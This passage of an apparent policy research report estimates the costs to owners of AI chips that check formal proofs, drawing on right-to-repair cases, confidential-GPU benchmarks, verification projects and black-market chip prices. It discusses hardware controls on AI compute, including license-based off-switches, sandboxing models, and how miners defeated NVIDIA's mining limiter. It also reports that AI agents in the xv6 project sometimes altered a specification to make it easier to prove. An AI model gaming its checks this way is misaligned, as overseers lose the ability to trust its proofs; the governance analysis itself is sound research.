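| Price of tools | "Fair and reasonable", loosely defined | "Fair and reasonable", judged partly by what dealers pay |
| Farmers' right to sue over repairs | Given up | Unaffected |
| Status in early December 2026 | Proposed | Awaiting the judge's signature |

Ferguson (2026) emphasizes in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that Deere must consider whether farmers can afford the tools, so it can't offer them at a price nobody would pay. But affordability is only one of seven factors, and the order doesn't specify how to weigh them. A subscription that is cheap for a 5,000-acre farm might be expensive for a small one.

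Another gap concerns engines that Deere buys from an unnamed manufacturer, "Company A", for a limited number of models. Owners of those machines won't be able to reprogram the engine's computers until Company A agrees.

Nathan Proctor of U.S. PIRG considers the FTC agreement much better than the class settlement. Techdirt, in *FTC Strikes Settlement With John Deere On 'Right To Repair'* (2026), doubts that the government will enforce the agreement and says that no state has yet enforced its own right-to-repair law. The agreement at least requires Deere to submit reports, every 60 days at first and then annually.

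The judge still has to approve both settlements. The FTC lists its case as pending, but Tallahatchie News' *FTC settlement would expand John Deere repair access* notes that Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Missouri farmer asked the court to suspend the class settlement's deadlines because of missing invoices and duplicate entries in the records of 13 farms. The court scheduled a hearing for December 4. Unless it changes the timetable, farmers have until December 31 to file claims.

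### Whether lawful tools will replace cracked ones

Deere had begun to open its software before it settled, launching a new tool called Operations Center PRO Service on July 31, 2025. According to Construction Equipment's *Deere Answers Call for Self Repair*, a license starts at $195 per machine per year and includes reprogramming. That is less than the price of one authorization visit in 2017, but a farm with ten machines would pay $1,950 a year, enough for five one-hour visits at 2017 prices.

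These changes make it possible to test why farmers wanted cracked software. If they wanted it for repairs, many should switch to the lawful tool, and demand for cracked diagnostic programs should fall. If they wanted more power, a higher speed limit or a tractor without emissions controls, the lawful tool won't help them and demand should stay about the same.

Tsai quotes a September 2026 *Wired* report that PRO Service had about a thousand daily users after a year, and that Deere was struggling to make customers aware of it. That number looks low, but a farmer needs a repair tool only when something breaks. If the average customer used it on ten days a year, a thousand daily users would mean about 36,500 customers. The order requires Deere to report to the FTC every license it sells, and the totals will be a much better measure if the agency publishes them.

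Researchers can't tell from sales of Deere's lawful tool how many buyers used to rely on cracked software, since most may have called the dealer instead. They would also need to watch the forums and count requests for repair software separately from requests for speed or emissions changes. Requests for repair software should fall after July 2025, and again as Deere adds the remaining functions. One of these is offline reprogramming, due by December 31, 2026, which matters on farms with a poor internet connection.

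Other changes could distort the result. For example, the end of criminal prosecutions over delete kits might increase requests to remove tractors' emissions controls. Some farmers who already have a free pirated copy may also keep using it for repairs to save $195, so continued use wouldn't prove that they wanted anything illegal.

Owners of Deere machines with Company A's engines have the same complaints as other Deere owners and can visit the same forums, but they can't yet buy all the lawful tools. If requests for cracked software fall for other Deere machines but not for theirs, lawful access is the likely reason.

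Even if the lawful tool drew away only some users of cracked software, it would change who remains in the illegal market. Suppose 10,000 farmers use cracked software, 7,000 of them only for repairs and 3,000 to alter speed, power or emissions. If 60% of the repair-only users switch to the lawful tool, 5,800 users remain, and the share who want forbidden changes rises from 30% to 52%. Inspectors who found a cracked copy would then be much more likely to have found a farmer using it for those changes.

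A regulator of proof-checking hardware could offer lawful access through a quick appeal for owners whose harmless programs fail the check. For the appeal to work as well as a farmer's own repair tool, the regulator would have to decide it before the owner lost a season's research, and charge a fee a small laboratory could afford. The appeal would not satisfy anyone who wanted to run a program the rule was meant to forbid.

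## Engineering measurements: what proof checking would cost a chip's owner

Nobody has built a chip that demands a formal proof before it runs a program, so no owner has paid for one. Engineers have measured some of the likely costs separately, mostly on hardware and software made for other purposes. The penalty has five parts:

- secure hardware that checks programs and detects tampering
- the time it takes to check a proof
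- the cost of producing the proof
- delay and failure when the chip refuses a valid program
- programs that nobody can prove at all

Hardware, proof checking and proof production mainly cost money. They can also slow the chip down. An owner can usually make up for the lost speed by buying more chips, but that doesn't help when the chips won't run a program at all.

### Secure hardware

The circuits that enforce a rule take up very little of a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design for a small circuit that lets its part of the chip work only if it has recently received a signed license. The circuit sends out a random number, and a licensing authority signs a license for that number. The circuit then checks the signature and adds to an allowance that falls with each operation. Petrie would spread 10,000 copies of the circuit across a chip, so an attacker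 would have to disable most of them without damaging anything else. The copies would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes an even smaller design, a security module for computing on secret data. The whole module would take up 0.046% of the area of an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, and the logic that enforces the module's security policy would take up about 0.001%. Neither design checks formal proofs, and a chip's price depends on more than its area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) predicts that additional research and testing will add to the cost.

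The enclosure around the chip may cost more than the circuits inside it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with sensors and a guarantee processor, which monitors what the chip does. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to release heat while keeping tools out. The paper doesn't estimate the enclosure's price.

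For security, nobody should be able to reopen the enclosure, which makes repairs a problem. If a box holds eight chips and each has a 5% chance of failing in a year, there is a 34% chance that at least one fails that year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, but one spare for every eight would add 12.5% to the cost of the chips.

The guarantee processor also has to encrypt data that leaves the box. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic over an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. If the chip's main memory were outside the box, encrypting the traffic between them would take about 11%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says published research has not addressed how much routing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor would slow the chip.

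### GPUs in confidential mode

The closest thing to a measurement comes from confidential computing, a mode that some AI chips already have. In this mode, the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the rest of the machine, and a remote customer can verify which software the machine loaded. Cloud customers can use the mode to hide their data from the company that owns the hardware.

Confidential mode doesn't check proofs or refuse programs. Petrie and Aarne add that NVIDIA doesn't claim its version can withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The slowdown therefore indicates the overhead of guarding a chip's traffic, but not that of the proofs or the enclosure.

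*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests B200 chips with confidential computing on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) test the older H100.

| Chip and task | Speed lost in confidential mode |
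|---|---|
| B200, running a language model with well-tuned software | 1% to 3% |
| B200, training a model on eight chips | 10% to 13% |
| B200, running a language model with standard software | 30% to 40% |
| H100, running one language model | 15% to 17.5% |
| H100, repeatedly switching between models | 31% to 41% |

Wang and colleagues report speed gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for the two models they tested, but they calculate each gap as a percentage of the slower speed. As a percentage of normal speed, the losses are 15% and 17.5%. The larger figures are still useful because an owner who loses 15% of each GPU's speed needs 17.7% more GPUs to do the same work.

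Confidential mode hardly slows calculations inside the GPU. The delay comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the B200 one instruction to start a calculation took about 16 millionths of a second in confidential mode and 3.5 normally. Confidential mode made their test program 2.4 times slower when it sent 181 of these instructions for every step, but only 4% slower when it bundled them into one.

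Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown. But they compared the two modes on the same machine, and their explanation accounts for both the good and bad results. Much of the slowdown should disappear as programmers adapt their software, except in training, where chips constantly exchange encrypted data.

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept 1% to 2% in extra cost under ordinary conditions, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if their leaders strongly supported the scheme. Well-tuned software on a B200 would meet the 5% limit when running models but not when training them.

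### Why checking a proof is cheap

Each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by a stated rule. The checker looks up the rule, fills in the symbols and compares the result with the step as written. If they match, it moves to the next step. Because this requires no search, a program as short as the 300-line Metamath checker can check a proof in time proportional to the proof's length.

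Someone searching for a proof has to guess. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10^20 possible sequences of 20 steps, but the checker reads only the one the searcher submits.

Even when each step of a proof takes little time to check, the total time can be long, because proofs about real software are very long. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Its kernel, the core that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, has 6,657 lines of code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and also covers a few simple programs that run on the kernel.

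Checking everything took 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. At five cents per core-hour, that would cost less than $2. The agents later translated the proof into Lean, another proof language, where checking was about five times faster.

A chip would have to check a proof only once for each version of a program. Alternatively, a trusted laboratory could check the proof and sign a certificate, and each chip would then verify only the signature. Nobody has measured proof checking on a drone that needs a new proof before every maneuver, where it would be a bigger problem because even a one-second delay could make the drone crash.

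### The falling cost of producing proofs

The standard example of a verified program is seL4, another operating system kernel, with about 8,700 lines of code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified it, the project took about 25 person-years, including design and new tools. The group thinks it could repeat the work in less than ten. At $200,000 per person-year, 25 person-years would cost $5 million, or about $570 per line.

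AI has made this work much cheaper, and most of the change is very recent. In 2025, language models still struggled with the verifiable form of Rust. Bursuc and colleagues think this was partly because it makes programmers deal with details of real machines, such as numbers too large for the computer to store. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had failed on an example from the seL4 proof. Both models identified its source but misused a standard proof command.

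Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6 later that year. They used Anthropic's Claude models and took 102 days from initial idea to completion. They spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions and also rented cloud computers. The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

The full cost was much higher than the price of the subscriptions. Two experts supervised the agents and typed about 160,000 words of instructions. If both worked full time, their labor came to a little over half a person-year, or $112,000 at the salary above. The agents also read 174 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. At a hypothetical 50 cents per million tokens, those would have cost $87,000. The total would then be about $200,000, or $30 per line.

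The two kernels are not equally useful. The xv6 proof does not show that one program cannot leak data to another, or that a program will ever finish, but it does cover several processor cores running at once and many details of the hardware. The drop from $570 to $30 per line is therefore only a rough indication of how much AI has saved.

Another, less encouraging estimate starts from the number of separate statements to prove in seL4, which Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026) put at 70,000 to 140,000 in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*. The higher figure includes statements that seL4's developers later revised. One AI prover costs an average of $12.60 per statement, and at that rate proving them all would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. That average comes from benchmark problems, and thousands of routine statements about one program may be cheaper to prove. Xu and colleagues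 also built a prover that cost between a fifth and a half as much to run as a competing one.

Owners would need an updated proof whenever the software changed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof for 26 new versions of xv6, because even a small edit moves other parts of the program in memory. A typical update took the agents 35 minutes and two instructions from a human, and the slowest took 12 hours.

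The cost per owner depends mostly on how many people use the program. If a company spends $200,000 to verify a program and sells it to 100,000 customers, the proof costs each of them $2. A laboratory that writes its own software would have to pay the whole $200,000. A mandate could therefore push researchers with unusual programs toward uncertified chips, even if it cost buyers of popular software almost nothing.

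### Good programs that fail the check

No one has measured how often a proof-checking chip would refuse a valid program. Petrie and Aarne list keeping false alarms rare among their 25 design goals but don't estimate how often false alarms would happen.

The failure rate of AI provers gives some idea of the burden on a chip's owner. The prover from Xu and colleagues solved 89.2% of the problems in a benchmark drawn from program verification. They also report that a leading commercial prover, Aleph, solved 94% of another benchmark. But a program needs a proof of every statement, so even 94% is low. If a program has 100 statements and the prover has an independent 94% chance of proving each, it has a 0.2% chance of proving them all on the first attempt.

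In practice, a prover can try again or ask a human for help, as in the xv6 project, which results in a delay instead of a permanent refusal. For a company with 1,000 GPUs that cost $2 an hour each, a 12-hour delay costs $24,000 if they all sit idle. It costs much less if the company can keep running the previous version.

A chip that never accepts an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI chips. Programmers can often rewrite a program in a form that is easier to prove safe.

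Rewriting could be a serious burden for AI developers. Petrie and Aarne discuss a rule under which the developer declares every calculation in advance and the chip checks the list. This works for a simple neural network, which always performs the same calculations, but not for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses different parts of its network depending on the text. The chip would have to check such a model's calculations as they happened, or block the model. Several models in the confidential-computing tests are of this type.

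Appeals could also be awkward, because a company that believes the chip has wrongly refused its program may not want to show a regulator its secret training method. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the company could build a small, harmless program that triggers the same error.

The security hardware can fail too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that false tamper alerts could interfere with training. Some proposed enclosures would destroy the chip after an alert. If a $30,000 chip in such an enclosure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alert each year, the average loss is $30 a year, but an owner who gets a false alert loses the whole chip. In Petrie's license design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an owner who couldn't reach the licensing authority after a power cut would have a chip that didn't work.

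### Neural networks under a strict check

The owner's largest potential loss is the use of programs for which nobody can produce a proof. If these include neural networks, as Tegmark and Omohundro expect, a strict checker would reject today's AI models.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that owners could eventually run ordinary programs that are just as good as neural networks. In their view, neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train. A training program can adjust billions of numbers by small amounts and check whether the answers improve. An ordinary program is much harder to improve this way, because changing one symbol may break it completely. But the network's advantage ends once it has learned a task, because an ordinary program that used the same method could then run just as fast on the same kind of chip.

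They describe two ways to get such a program. An AI system could write it directly, much as a scientist turns an intuition about falling objects into an equation. Or researchers could use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, to find the method a network has learned and convert it into code.

The argument gives a good reason to think that verified code need not be slow, but it doesn't show that anyone can write the code. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that neural networks do worse than older methods on basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation (estimating values between known points), but these tasks are far simpler than holding a conversation. They also admit that an AI system may need roughly human-level intelligence to turn all of its own knowledge into code, and that this might be too late for the method to provide safety. Nobody has published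 a verified program that replaces a modern language model, so nobody has measured the speed or cost of one.

The xv6 project makes part of the plan more plausible, because it shows that AI can produce enormous proofs about ordinary code. But people had already written xv6 and understood how it worked. A language model consists of a fairly short program and billions of numbers produced by training. Proving that the program multiplies those numbers correctly is much like verifying xv6. Proving that the model will never help someone make a virus would also require knowing what the numbers do.

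It would also need an exact definition of "help someone make a virus". Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, doubt that a chip could check compliance with safety rules entirely by itself. They write that "malicious intent is not a technical property observable on-chip". They also expect that, at least at first, many safety properties of advanced AI will be impossible to define precisely enough for an automatic check. This is a notable concession because one of the four authors, David Dalrymple, came up with the original idea of a chip that would enforce its rules fully automatically.

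Even an exact specification can be wrong. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their theorem about surviving a crash was worthless, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, which the two had not read in full. Earlier, agents had sometimes changed a specification to make it easier to prove. A checker would accept a valid proof in either case, so people have to read the specification themselves. For the main xv6 theorem, they would have to read 4,627 lines of definitions and a published model of the processor.

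A less ambitious rule would let owners keep their neural networks. The xv6 proof covers a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a user can run any unverified program. The program can print any text, but it can't damage the kernel, and it can change only files it already has permission to use. A certified chip could similarly confine a language model without anyone understanding how the model works. This would help prevent the model from tampering with its own computer, but not from giving a user dangerous advice.

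### Proving which network ran

A regulator could also test and approve specific neural networks, then require owners to prove that they ran one of them. Cryptographers have developed proofs that can show, without revealing a network's weights, that the network produced a particular answer.

These proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested the zkLLM system on Llama-2-7B, a small language model by current standards. Producing the proof took 388 seconds, and verifying it took 2.4 seconds. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives a proving time of just under 15 minutes. If a model needed one second to answer, adding a 388-second proof would make each answer take hundreds of times as long.

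Most of the extra work comes from translating the network's arithmetic into a form that suits cryptography. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) says this often makes the calculation 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. Parallel processing helps only up to a point. In a test that *zkComposer* (2026) reports, proving on a machine with 192 processor cores stopped getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. In *NanoZK* (2026), one component of a network took five or six seconds to prove and about 0.02 seconds to verify.

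*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a lighter method that avoids most of this overhead. The computer commits to a record of its calculations in about six milliseconds, then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The assurance is presumably weaker, because the verifier doesn't see all the values.

These figures would greatly overstate the overhead of proof-checking hardware. An owner needs a new cryptographic proof for every answer, whereas a proof about a program stays valid until the program changes. The cryptographic proof also shows only which network ran, which a secure chip could establish with far less computation by checking the network's signature before loading it. Cryptographic proofs are more useful when the verifier has no secure chip to trust.

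### Penalties under three rules

The penalty depends mainly on what the chip has to check. The table gives rough estimates for a company that spends $10 million on computing, nearly all of it to train and run neural networks. Each figure is the combined price and functionality penalty as a share of that spending.

For a signed license, the low estimate assumes that the chip needs only Petrie's circuits and that its price rises in proportion to their area. The middle estimate adds the slowdown from confidential mode on a B200 with well-tuned software. The high estimate uses the slowdown on the H100.

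A rule about a property of the code might limit the size of a training run or require a sandbox. The low estimate assumes well-tuned software and proofs whose cost many customers share. The middle estimate assumes a company that mostly trains models and loses 13% of its speed, so it needs 15% more chips. It also pays $200,000 for a proof of its own software, which adds another 2%. The high estimate assumes the same proof but standard software that loses 40% of its speed, so the company needs 67% more chips.

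For a rule about safe behavior, the low estimate assumes that Tegmark and Omohundro are right and that verified programs replace neural networks at the same speed. The middle estimate assumes that nobody can replace the networks that do half of the company's work, and the high estimate assumes that nobody can replace any of the company's networks. The company loses at least what it was willing to pay for the computing, and probably more.

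| What the chip checks | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed license | 0.5% | 3% | 20% |
| A property of the code | 3% | 17% | 69% |
| The safety of the program's behavior | 3% | 50% or more | 100% or more |

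## Market reports: how buyers of AI chips respond to restricted models

NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, has twice sold chips it had deliberately made worse at certain tasks. In 2021 it slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, and since 2022 it has designed weaker AI chips for China to comply with US export rules. Buyers could compare these chips with unrestricted ones, so prices give some idea of how much they minded the restrictions.

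A ban on sale also creates demand. But a Chinese company that pays a smuggler for a banned chip may have no complaint about the chip itself, whereas a miner who pays extra for a card without the mining limiter wants to avoid a restriction built into the hardware, much like an owner who wants to escape a proof check.

### The mining limiter

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum bought so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Miners earn money by having their cards guess answers to puzzles, and a card's income is roughly proportional to its guesses per second, or hash rate. When NVIDIA launched the $329 GeForce RTX 3060 in February 2021, its software detected Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half, without slowing games. In May, NVIDIA extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate".

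Versions of the last three models without the limiter were already in circulation. Resellers advertised them as unlimited and generally asked more for them. Because the two versions were otherwise the same card, the premium at any given time is a good measure of the value of the lost function.

In a hypothetical example, a card earns $4 a day from mining without the limiter and $2 with it. A miner who plans to mine for a year would pay up to $730 more for the card without the limiter. A gamer loses nothing from the limiter but might still pay extra to avoid it, because they could later resell the card to a miner. Uncertified chips could likewise appeal to owners whom the check never restricts, if they expect to resell the chips to someone it would restrict.

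The premium depended on the limiter continuing to work. In March 2021, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on some RTX 3060s. Mining programs reached about 70% of full speed on limited cards by August, and full speed by May 2022. The miner in the example would lose $438 a year at 70% of full speed and nothing at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which left the limiter with little purpose, and NVIDIA's later drivers reportedly dropped it.

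Cards with the mining limiter still sold well because chips were scarce, gamers wanted the cards, and even a card mining at half speed could make money while Ethereum's price was high. Total sales are therefore a poor guide to how much miners disliked the limiter.

Unlike a proof checker, the limiter also had to recognize the forbidden program and let everything else run, so a miner could get around it with a program it didn't recognize. A proof checker requires a proof from every program, so disguising one wouldn't get it through.

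### Weaker chips for China

In October 2022, the US government banned the sale to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as its A100 and H100 for most AI work but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The H800's links ran at less than half the speed of the H100's.

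Slower communication between chips would hardly affect a laboratory with a single chip, but it would affect a company training a model on thousands of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report describes how the company's engineers overlapped communication with calculation so that the chips spent less time waiting. Skilled programmers can thus reduce a functionality penalty without tampering with the chips.

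A year later, US officials changed the rules to cover the A800 and H800 too. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but slightly faster memory, and more of it. Training a model depends mostly on computing speed, while running a finished one often depends on memory. The H20 was therefore much worse than the H100 for buyers who wanted to train models, but only slightly worse, or no worse, for many who only wanted to run them.

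The supply of legal chips kept changing. According to CPO Magazine, the Trump administration at first called H20 sales a "loophole", then allowed them in July 2025 after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for a waiver. Washington now permits sales of the stronger H200 case by case. But Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that NVIDIA has stopped selling the H200 to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

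### The price of a smuggled server

The best price records are for a server with eight B300 chips, which are among NVIDIA's most powerful and which US rules bar from China. *倒卖B300*, in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), puts the server's US factory price at about $550,000 and gives Shenzhen dealers' quotes for April to October 2026. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) takes the earlier price from Financial Times interviews with Chinese dealers. 快科技's *對华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) gives the June price.

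Three reports cover the last few weeks. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) quotes $2.8 million for what the headline calls a rack, probably the same machine. *Hatszoros áron árulják az Nvidia chipjeit Kínában* (HardverFokusz, 2026) reports $3 million to $3.4 million at a Shenzhen market. The December figure comes from *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which repeats a report from the South China Morning Post.

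| Date | Asking price in China | Multiple of $550,000 |
|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | $0.6 million | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | $0.8 million to $1.0 million | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| June 2026 | Over $1.1 million | Over 2 |
| September 2026 | Over $2.2 million | Over 4 |
| October 10, 2026 | Over $2.5 million | Over 4.6 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
| Late November 2026 | $3.0 million to $3.4 million | 5.5 to 6.2 |
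| Early December 2026 | $3.0 million | 5.5 |

The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar, except in June, when the outlet gave its own dollar figure. Using 快科技's US price of about $400,000 would raise every multiple by more than a third.

Supply became scarcer as the machine's price rose fivefold. The machine itself didn't change, so performance can't explain the increase. In June, 快科技 attributed the rise mainly to US action against indirect routes into China. The Commerce Department then restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. The rule took effect on November 19, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

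### Was the premium worth the speed?

According to NVIDIA's specifications, a B300 calculates about 15 times as fast as an H20, and its memory is twice as fast. A server with eight B300s therefore matches about 120 H20s in computing speed but only 16 in memory speed. At a rough 2024 Chinese price of $13,000 each, 120 H20s would cost about $1.6 million and 16 about $200,000.

On those figures, a company that wanted to train models could justify a smuggled B300 server in April 2026, when it cost no more than about $1 million. At $3 million, it cost nearly twice as much as enough H20s to match its computing speed. For work limited by memory speed, the H20s were cheaper throughout. The comparison leaves out electricity and the difficulty of linking 120 chips, both of which favor the B300. It also assumes that buyers could still get H20s at the old price.

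Rental prices make the effect of the ban clearer. 方 reports that renting a B300 in the United States cost $7.19 an hour in late November, down from $7.72 in October. If that is the price per chip, eight chips rented around the clock would bring in about $504,000 a year. Excluding electricity costs, an American owner would recover the $550,000 purchase price in about 13 months, while someone who paid $3 million would need about six years at the same rates.

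Few companies would pay $3 million if they could rent the same chips abroad at American prices. After the November rule blocked much of this renting abroad, the price of renting B300s in China rose by nearly 10%. Like the foreign buyers of unlocked iPhones, these customers mainly lack a legal supply.

### Quotes without servers

All of these are asking prices, and some of the servers may not exist. 财经杂志 describes Zhou Zijie, a trader who flew to Shenzhen in August 2026 to broker B300 sales. He went to a hotel where a seller was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 people waiting, all of them middlemen. One seller who had a server would sell it only if the buyer also ordered about eight more for later delivery. One potential buyer sent forged bank records. After two months, Zhou had not completed a sale.

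Middlemen make demand hard to count. If 40 of them ask about one server for the same buyer, a dealer may think 40 buyers want it. A buyer may also see 40 advertisements for one machine. This could explain why the reports disagree about supply. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes thousands of B300s reportedly going on sale after the November rule, but a week later 方 reported that Shenzhen resellers had run out. Buyers were turning to older H200s, H100s and even A100s.

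There is some evidence of actual use. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. The chips amount to four servers, worth about $12 million at late November prices. They may belong to a China Telecom customer, so the finding doesn't prove that a state body bought them. HardverFokusz adds that the procurement records of Chinese state institutions include orders for banned products.

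Training a frontier model would take thousands of B300s. Buying 4,000 of them, or 500 servers, would cost $1.5 billion at $3 million a server, compared with $275 million at the US price. The buyer would also have to find those servers in a market where Zhou couldn't find one.

### Tracking and remote shutdown

Chinese officials objected to the idea of tracking AI chips before any US law required it. Soon after H20 sales resumed in 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA's executives. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that officials were worried about "tracking and positioning" features in the chips. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* says the officials wanted to know whether anyone could secretly access the chips.

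NVIDIA denied that its chips contain a kill switch, a built-in control that lets someone else turn them off. Its chief security officer, David Reber, published the denial in English and Chinese in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that the chips should not contain one either, because a hidden control would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit, and noted that CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems rely on the chips. He also cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for the government.

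That objection applies to some proof-checking designs more than others. A chip that checks proofs by itself needs no remote control. Petrie's off-switch circuit, however, needs licenses, and whoever issues them could shut a chip down by withholding them. Disclosing the license system would avoid the secrecy that NVIDIA criticizes, but a foreign owner would still depend on the issuer.

It is harder to tell whether tracking put buyers off. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. But Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning would serve that aim too. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China condemned a set of three US bills, only one of which concerns chip tracking.

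Buyers in 2026 seem to have responded mainly to scarcity. 方 relays a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 hardware budgets toward Chinese chips, and attributes the change to the interruption in supply. Black-market prices for B300s kept rising while Congress considered a tracking requirement. Those buyers evidently didn't fear hidden trackers enough to stop buying, although they may have believed NVIDIA's denial. A direct test would be to offer buyers tracked and untracked versions of the same chip, but nobody has done this yet.

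### Location checks in Congress

Lawmakers introduced the tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to China.

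The bill is now close to becoming law. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding it and the other two chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. One of the other two chip bills would ban sales of chips like the B300 to China for at least 18 months. The final text of the defense bill had not yet been released.

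The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March committee version, which gives the department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be periodic inspections rather than something inside the chip. Rehman argues that inspections should be random, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

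Another way to locate a chip is to send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometers away. Real networks are slower, which makes the estimate less exact. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the research center CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China.

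According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's text does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make the chip stop working outside a permitted area. An honest buyer should therefore lose almost no functionality, so sales under this law would show how buyers respond to being watched rather than to having programs blocked.

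Supporters and opponents of a US bill to prevent AI chip smuggling disagree about how it would affect sales. Three companies that develop tracking technology told congressional leaders in a letter that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC story. The companies acknowledged that they would benefit. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, fears that the bill will reduce exports. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, also warns of harm to the American AI chip industry.

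As reported, neither forecast includes a figure for sales lost to foreign makers. Tracking can't reduce NVIDIA's sales in China by much, because the company already tells investors to expect no revenue there. Any large loss would have to come from countries where customers can choose between American and foreign chips. If NVIDIA lost market share in those countries after the law took effect, but lost none in the United States, tracking would be a plausible cause, although a better foreign chip could produce the same pattern.

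NVIDIA has moved toward location checks. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing in December 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that NVIDIA staff privately told him they could build the tracking system. Foster is a sponsor of the chip-tracking bill. The industry association had publicly called the system "potentially infeasible".

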